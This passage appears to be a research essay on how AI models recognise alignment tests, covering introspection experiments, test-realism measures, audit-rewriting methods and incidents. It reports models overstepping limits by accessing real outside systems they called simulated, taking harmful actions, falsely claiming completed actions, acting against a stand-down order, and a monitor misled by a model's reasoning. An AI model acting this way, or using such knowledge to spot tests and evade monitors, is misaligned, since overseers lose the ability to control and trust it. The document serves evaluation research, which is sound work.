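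Readers can catch a quotation the verbalizer invented by looking at the text, but they can't check a claim that the model suspects a test in the same way. The verbalizer is also a large language model, so it could infer more than the activations contain. A description such as "this feels like a constructed scenario" is therefore better evidence when it recurs across tokens and when another method supports it.

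### Asking the model to notice

A model might also be able to report that something inside it is unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this by adding a direction that represents a known concept to a model's activations. To get the direction for "bread", for example, the researchers took the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. They then told the model that someone might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

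Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. The injections also did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

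The explanation in the prompt mattered a great deal. Without it, when the researchers asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

Whether the model reported a change depended on the direction in which its activations moved, as well as how far. It detected random directions only when they were about four times as strong as the concepts in the main experiment, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. The paper suggests that an anomaly detector might be responsible. If so, the detector seems to work better in some directions than others.

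Another experiment comes closer to testing how a model responds to unusual input. The researchers inserted "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models typically said it was an accident. When the researchers also added the direction for "bread" to the model's activations before the reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for choosing it. Adding the direction after the reply had no similar effect. The model's judgment of whether the word was odd therefore depended partly on its earlier activations.

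These experiments do well on the tests of new inputs and of changing behaviour, since injected concepts never appear in training. They are harder to compare with people, because nobody can inject a concept into a person. The forced replies are easier to compare, because people could rate how odd "bread" is as a response to each sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 and the other models tested are now old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current models.

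### Strangeness without a name

All these methods depend on human words at some point, and a feature may not match its label. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the feature that grew most on the financial crime scenarios was labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". It may respond to something those scenarios share with roleplay, such as an invented character, but the label is not enough to identify what they share.

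Labels also influence which features researchers investigate. The third-largest increase on the synthetic scenarios was in a feature called "Word fragments and partial tokens". It grew more than "Machine-generated text", but the researchers inhibited features that seemed relevant to fiction or testing, and this was not one of them. It may well be irrelevant, but if a model represented strangeness in a way people have no concept for, the feature would probably get a dull or misleading label like this one.

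A sparse autoencoder can also lack a feature for something the model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that a team had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive behind them. Anthropic reports that an automated investigator with an NLA and no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% with other tools.

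An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 also loses 30% of the variance in its reconstruction, and unusual inputs may differ from ordinary ones in that missing part. In the image network that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied, detecting foreign pictures depended almost entirely on low-variance directions. Sparse autoencoders and NLAs both learn by reducing squared error, so they give little weight to such directions. Nobody has shown that detecting unusual inputs depends on low-variance directions in language models, but a high reconstruction score does not rule it out.

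Models may be unable to put some information into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with how the brain adjusts posture and breathing through processes a person cannot observe. A model might likewise be unable to describe a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes it behave differently, even though other methods can detect the trigger in the model's activations.

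### Learning a model's concepts

People can sometimes learn a concept from examples before they have a word for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from its activations and kept those that another network could learn and that seemed to be missing from human games. Four grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and all four got better at finding its moves in new positions.

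Researchers could try the same with an unlabelled feature that is active on odd inputs. They could show people examples that do and do not activate it, then ask them to predict which new ones will. If people succeeded, they would have learned part of what the model treats as strange, even if they could not explain it. Four grandmasters are a small sample, though. Researchers can also use a strong chess program to check whether an unfamiliar move is good, but they have no similar check for strangeness.

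In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words instead. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. People can then use the word in ordinary prompts. One of their words controls the length of answers, and another makes answers more varied. People already have names for both ideas, so it is not yet clear whether the method can capture a concept that people lack.

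Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that sparse autoencoders are most useful when researchers don't know what to look for. If researchers already have a concept and labelled examples, a simple classifier trained on the activations may detect it better. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports using sparse autoencoders for discovery, because ranking features by growth turned up "Fake or suspicious content" without anyone specifying it first. To find strangeness that people have no name for, researchers would also need to alter the features with dull labels and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

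## How can alignment evaluations find inputs that people and models judge differently?

Evaluators can also look for disagreement without examining a model's internals, by having people and models judge the same inputs. The evaluators' own test scenarios are a good place to start.

### Whether test scenarios seem realistic

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, built 904 scenarios that test models for dishonesty, manipulation, scheming and other failures. They had people rate the realism of 100 scenarios, with five raters for each, and the average score was 4.10 out of 5. Models seem to judge realism much more strictly. In a study by Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, cited in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), models ranked 95% of test transcripts as less realistic than transcripts of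 real use.

These two figures come from different scenarios and measure different things, so they don't show that people find tests realistic and models don't. The 4.10 is an average of five ratings, which include how clear the user's intent is and whether the scenario tests what it should. The two ratings closest to realism were lower, at 3.91 for naturalness and 3.86 for plausibility. Someone could also rate a scenario 4 out of 5 and still identify it as the test when shown it next to a real conversation.

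Models, too, give high ratings when asked about plausibility. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), three models rated between 88% and 97% of 144 invented scenarios "very realistic". A model can therefore accept that something might happen in the world but, when asked another way, reject a transcript of it as a record of real use.

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) had people and a model, Qwen3-32B, rate scenarios that give an AI agent a chance to pursue a hidden goal. Both used nearly the same rubric, with scores from 1 to 4. The model's ratings averaged 3.21 across 200 scenarios. People rated 40 scenarios and gave high scores to the setting (3.83) and the agent's role (3.88), but lower ones to whether the task could be solved (2.70) and whether the tools suited it (2.93). Ruan and colleagues describe the two sets of ratings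 as consistent, but people and the model could still disagree about individual scenarios even if their averages are similar.

The most direct comparison is in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), where people and models both had to decide whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83, and a simple human baseline reached 0.92 (guessing would give 0.5). People were better than models at spotting tests, the opposite of what the 4.10 and the 95% seem to indicate.

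Models may have caught up with people since then. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies did best. They did not test people on these transcripts, so the gap could have closed or only narrowed.

Their measure is useful for finding disagreements. They show a model a transcript, ask several yes-or-no questions about where it came from, and compute

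P(eval) = "test" answers / questions asked

If four of five answers point to a test, P(eval) is 0.8. The result depends on the questions, and a set that works well for one model can lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08. It also depends on which model wrote the assistant's side of the conversation, which alone explained 11.25% of the variation in P(eval) among real transcripts. Models from all three companies rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, although every conversation in the comparison was real. A high P(eval) can therefore be mostly a reaction to the assistant's style rather than to the situation.

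### Rewriting a test with the target's help

Ahlqvist and colleagues use the model's own judgment to make tests more realistic. They work with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model, the auditor, tests another, the target. The auditor starts from a short instruction about what to test. It then invents a scenario, writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. In September 2026 they described a method called critique refinement, which adds several steps before each of the auditor's messages:

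1. The auditor drafts a message or tool result.
2. A copy of the target reads the draft in context and writes a critique of whatever makes it look like a test.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. A copy of the target compares the two versions and picks the one that looks more like real use.
5. The auditor repeats steps 2 to 4 on the winner.

In the main version, the auditor does this for four drafts in parallel, with two rounds of critique each. A copy of the target then picks one of the four through a knockout tournament, and the audit continues with that message.

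To score a finished audit, the researchers have a copy of the target compare it with 40 real transcripts, half of them ordinary chats and half coding sessions:

realism win rate = comparisons in which the audit seems more realistic / all comparisons

A rate of 50% would mean that the model cannot tell audits from real use. The 95% in the earlier study corresponds to a rate of 5%. These are the rates for 149 test instructions:

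| Target | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four rates improved, but none came close to 50%. A rate can also be too high. In a related experiment, the rate for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 66% to 83%, so Haiku was ranking audits as more realistic than real use. Its rankings reflected some difference between the two, but in the wrong direction.

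Most of the improvement seems to come from the critiques. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, 16 rounds of critique on a single draft raised the rate from 9% to 34%, while picking the best of several drafts without critique barely helped. Without critiques, extra drafts only give the auditor more chances to get lucky, because nothing identifies what it should fix.

### Ordinary tasks in simulated surroundings

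For coding tests, Ahlqvist and colleagues also replaced part of the simulation with a real harness, the program that gives a coding agent's model its standing instructions and tools. Their second method, DISH, runs the target model inside a harness such as Claude Code and intercepts the messages between them, so the auditor can still control what the target sees.

DISH raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the other three targets were not statistically significant. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest rate for every target, though only 9% for GPT-5.5.

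Most of these tests involved dramatic situations, such as a chance for the model to copy itself elsewhere, and the drama could have revealed that they were tests. To check, the researchers took the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, so that the tasks were real and mostly mundane, and had the auditor simulate the rest. Even so, when the target compared each simulated session with the original, neither method alone raised the rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

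A model can therefore recognize a test from its simulated surroundings even when the task is ordinary. These sessions are good candidates for inputs that seem routine to people but staged to a model. However, the researchers did not ask people to compare the same pairs, and a programmer who read the simulated tool results closely might notice the same flaws.

### When a more realistic test becomes a different test

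Critique refinement can make an audit drift from its purpose. The easiest way to make a test of dishonesty look real is to remove the part that tests honesty, since most real conversations don't include one. Scores for how well the auditor followed its instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.73 in audits of GPT-5.5 and fell less for the other targets.

Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the larger drop to GPT-5.5's critiques. Only about 9% of these stayed focused on the test's specific aim, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. When Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques instead, the audits followed their instructions again. The gains in realism remained among only the audits that had stayed close to their instructions, so drift does not explain them.

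Rewriting also changed which misbehaviour appeared. The new audits were longer and less blunt, and built up to the harmful request more slowly. Overall misbehaviour scores rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5.

In one original scenario, GPT-5.5 monitored a power station's emissions, found falsified reports and alerted the regulator after its superiors had told it to stand down. In the rewritten version, nobody gave it that order and a manager was available, so it raised one authorised alert and left the rest to management. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, behaved worse after the rewrite. It had refused nine times when a user bluntly asked to buy illegal drugs, but when the system looked like an ordinary online shop and the user wrote like an ordinary customer, it searched the listings and recommended sellers, then caught itself one message later.

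Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it had not done, such as sending an email when it had no email tool. The original audits were too short and had too few tools for this to come up.

Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that ordinary audits may have underestimated some models' misbehaviour because the models suspected a test. That is plausible, but the rewritten audits present subtler temptations as well as looking less like tests. Sonnet 4.6 might have recommended the drug sellers because it no longer suspected a test, or because the request no longer looked harmful. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the temptation the same and change only the signs of a test.

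### Starting from real conversations

Auditors can avoid some of the simulation by continuing a real session. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does this and compares each continuation's realism win rate with that of the original session, because some real sessions look odd to a model from the start. Suppose a real session wins 40% of its comparisons and its continuation wins 35%. The audit has lowered realism by 5 points, whereas a comparison with 50% would suggest a drop of 15. The real transcripts used for comparison include some with misbehaviour, because otherwise misbehaviour alone could reveal that a transcript came from an audit.

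A continuation still tests for something its author thought of. To look for failures that nobody predicted, evaluators can search past conversations. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. A reasoning model looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. It then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, quotes the evidence and rates the severity from 0 to 7. Models then group similar cases to reveal patterns.

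Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 20 in 1,000 of the flagged conversations would, compared with 10 in 1,000 of the others. Mood alone is therefore a weak signal, and finding the violations depends mostly on the reasoning model. OpenAI's newer models were better at this than its older ones when Sheahan compared their judgments with human experts' labels.

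Many of the failures began with requests that few people would think to put in a safety test. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether it should delete whole rows. ChatGPT assumed it should, and the user lost all the data. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. Both requests look routine to a person, and the failures became obvious only from what the users wrote next.

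The method depends on users reacting, so it will probably miss failures that people enjoy, such as flattery. It also finds mistakes whether or not the input was unusual to the model. For example, the macro request might have been familiar to ChatGPT, which might have made the mistake only because the request was ambiguous. To find out, someone would need to measure how unusual the request was to the model.

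### Rating every input twice

A more direct search would give each input two ratings, one from people and one from the model. Golan and colleagues synthesised pictures to make two models disagree, but an evaluator could also select existing inputs on which people and one model disagree:

1. Collect inputs from several sources, such as real conversations, existing tests and altered copies of both.
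2. Have several people rate how unusual each input seems, without telling them where it came from.
3. Compute a model-side score, such as perplexity, activation distance or P(eval).
4. Rank the inputs from most ordinary to most unusual on both scales, and subtract:

   disagreement = model rank − human rank

5. Read the inputs with the largest positive and negative differences, then test how the model behaves on them.

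A large positive number means the input is ordinary to people but unusual by the model-side score, and a large negative number means the reverse.

Here are six invented inputs with invented ranks, where 1 is the most ordinary. Swahili speakers rated the Swahili request. Activation distance is measured from a reference set of English conversations. The disagreement is in brackets.

| Input | People | Perplexity | Activation distance | P(eval) |
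|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to move a dentist's appointment | 1 | 4 (+3) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| A similar request in Swahili | 2 | 6 (+4) | 6 (+4) | 2 (0) |
| A routine coding task with simulated tool results | 3 | 2 (−1) | 4 (+1) | 6 (+3) |
| A refund request for birdseed that a parrot ordered by voice | 4 | 5 (+1) | 2 (−2) | 3 (−1) |
| Company emails that reveal the model's own misconduct | 5 | 3 (−2) | 3 (−2) | 5 (0) |
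| One meaningless phrase repeated 200 times | 6 | 1 (−5) | 5 (−1) | 4 (−2) |

With perplexity, the evaluator would read the Swahili request and the repeated phrase first. The phrase is bizarre to people but easy for a model to predict after a few repetitions. With activation distance, the Swahili request still has the largest positive difference, but the parrot and the company emails share the largest negative one. With P(eval), the coding task comes first, though people and models differ little on it under the other two scores. An alignment evaluator would probably care most about the coding task, because the result suggests that a test of routine work is not measuring routine behaviour.

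The emails show why one score is not enough. They could be easy to predict because stories about misbehaving AI systems are common in the training data, and the model could recognise them as a test for the same reason. People and the model would then seem to disagree if we used perplexity, but seem to agree if we used P(eval).

Ranks can also mislead. The dentist's appointment gets +3 under perplexity only because three other inputs are even easier to predict. An evaluator should look at the original scores before interpreting a difference in rank. If the model-side score is P(eval), people should also judge whether each input comes from a test. Otherwise the disagreement might come from measuring two different things, as with the 4.10 and the 95%.

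Human ratings are noisy as well. If individual ratings of an input have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of five has a standard error of about 0.45, so a half-point gap between two inputs could easily be due to chance. The largest disagreements between people and models in a long list will include many inputs whose ratings were off by chance. Rating these inputs again with new raters and differently worded questions can help identify them.

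Any disagreement that remains still needs further investigation. For the Swahili request, the evaluator could check whether the model handles it worse than the English one. For the coding task, the evaluator could replace the simulated tool results with real ones and see whether the model acts differently.

### Real systems that a model called simulated

Models can also mistake real situations for tests, which can do more damage than recognising a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

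In July, Anthropic reported on three of these incidents and said that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that this explanation relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now describes the behaviour as misaligned, with biased reasoning about the evidence and a reckless willingness to continue.

Two of the four models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but wrongly assumed it had permission. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 mistook the systems for part of the exercise but did not call them simulated.

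Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't considered the question for the rest. For the research model, separate copies judged 66% of the results to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% for the model itself during the period when it was debating whether the internet was real.

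Much of the error therefore seems to come from the model's history in the task rather than an inability to read the evidence. Training may also have contributed. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards concluding that a system is simulated whenever they are unsure. Such a model would treat a real system as the unusual case.

A search that compares people's ratings with a model's could easily miss this disagreement. If an evaluator showed the model each result separately, the model would call most of them real, and people presumably would too. The disagreement appears only when the model judges each result after hours of its own work on the task, so the evaluator would have to score each input together with everything that came before it.

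### Behaviour under suspicion

Strange inputs can make a model suspect that it is being tested, as happened when Anthropic recreated the incidents in simulation. In 150 runs of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so 31% and 33% of the time. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that something about the situation was fake, so the experiment cannot show what these models would do if they were convinced that the systems were real.

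Evaluators can't correct for a model's suspicion by assuming that it improves behaviour. When researchers inhibited signs of suspicion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose in some scenarios. But in Anthropic's recreation, harmful actions went together with a stated belief that the situation was fake. Suspicion might make a model more careful if it thinks someone is grading its ethics, but less careful if it thinks nobody can get hurt.

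Evaluators can partly address this problem by running the same situation several times and varying the signs of whether it is real. Anthropic did this with the Mythos 5 transcript, starting at the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan. Signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of runs either way. It always abandoned its original route only when told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

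A model's answers about realism can therefore change a great deal while its actions stay the same. Mythos 5's answers also varied with their apparent audience. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not see.

This is a problem for realism win rate and P(eval), since both rely on a model's stated judgment, usually from a copy that only reads the transcript. Internal signals avoid this reliance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the activations of each of the six models it studied, but such a signal may not affect what a model does. A better check is to change a cue and see whether the model acts differently. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how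 often Opus 4.7 touched the company's system, while a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of runs in which it did so from 69% to 23%.

### Hiding a cue instead of removing it

Critique refinement optimises an audit against the target model's judgment of realism, so it can exploit flaws in that judgment. Like an adversarial example, a rewritten audit might change the model's stated judgment while leaving other signs of a test in place, including signs the model could use when deciding how to act.

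Ahlqvist and colleagues measured a simple version of this problem in a separate experiment. The auditor produced several versions of each audit of Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers picked the most realistic one. The chosen versions had a realism win rate of 26% on the comparisons used to choose them, but 18% on separate comparisons. Critique refinement avoids this error because it does not use the final comparisons to choose messages. But copies of the same model write the critiques, pick the messages and judge the result, so any blind spot they share would go unnoticed.

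Some evidence suggests that the improvement is more than a change in the score. Targets voiced less suspicion in the rewritten audits, and a researcher who read 65 transcripts without knowing which method had produced them also found less stated suspicion in the rewritten ones. But a model can remain suspicious without saying so. The researchers could access the models only through the companies' services, so they could not examine activations, which might have shown unstated suspicion.

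The method also gives the target some influence over its own test. To pass, a model could deliberately write critiques that steer the auditor away from anything difficult. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but did not investigate it. GPT-5.5's critiques had a similar effect, apparently unintentionally.

A better check would be a judge that had no part in the rewriting, such as a different model, a classifier trained on activations, or people who compare the audits with real transcripts. The judge should also decide without reading the target's explanation. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.
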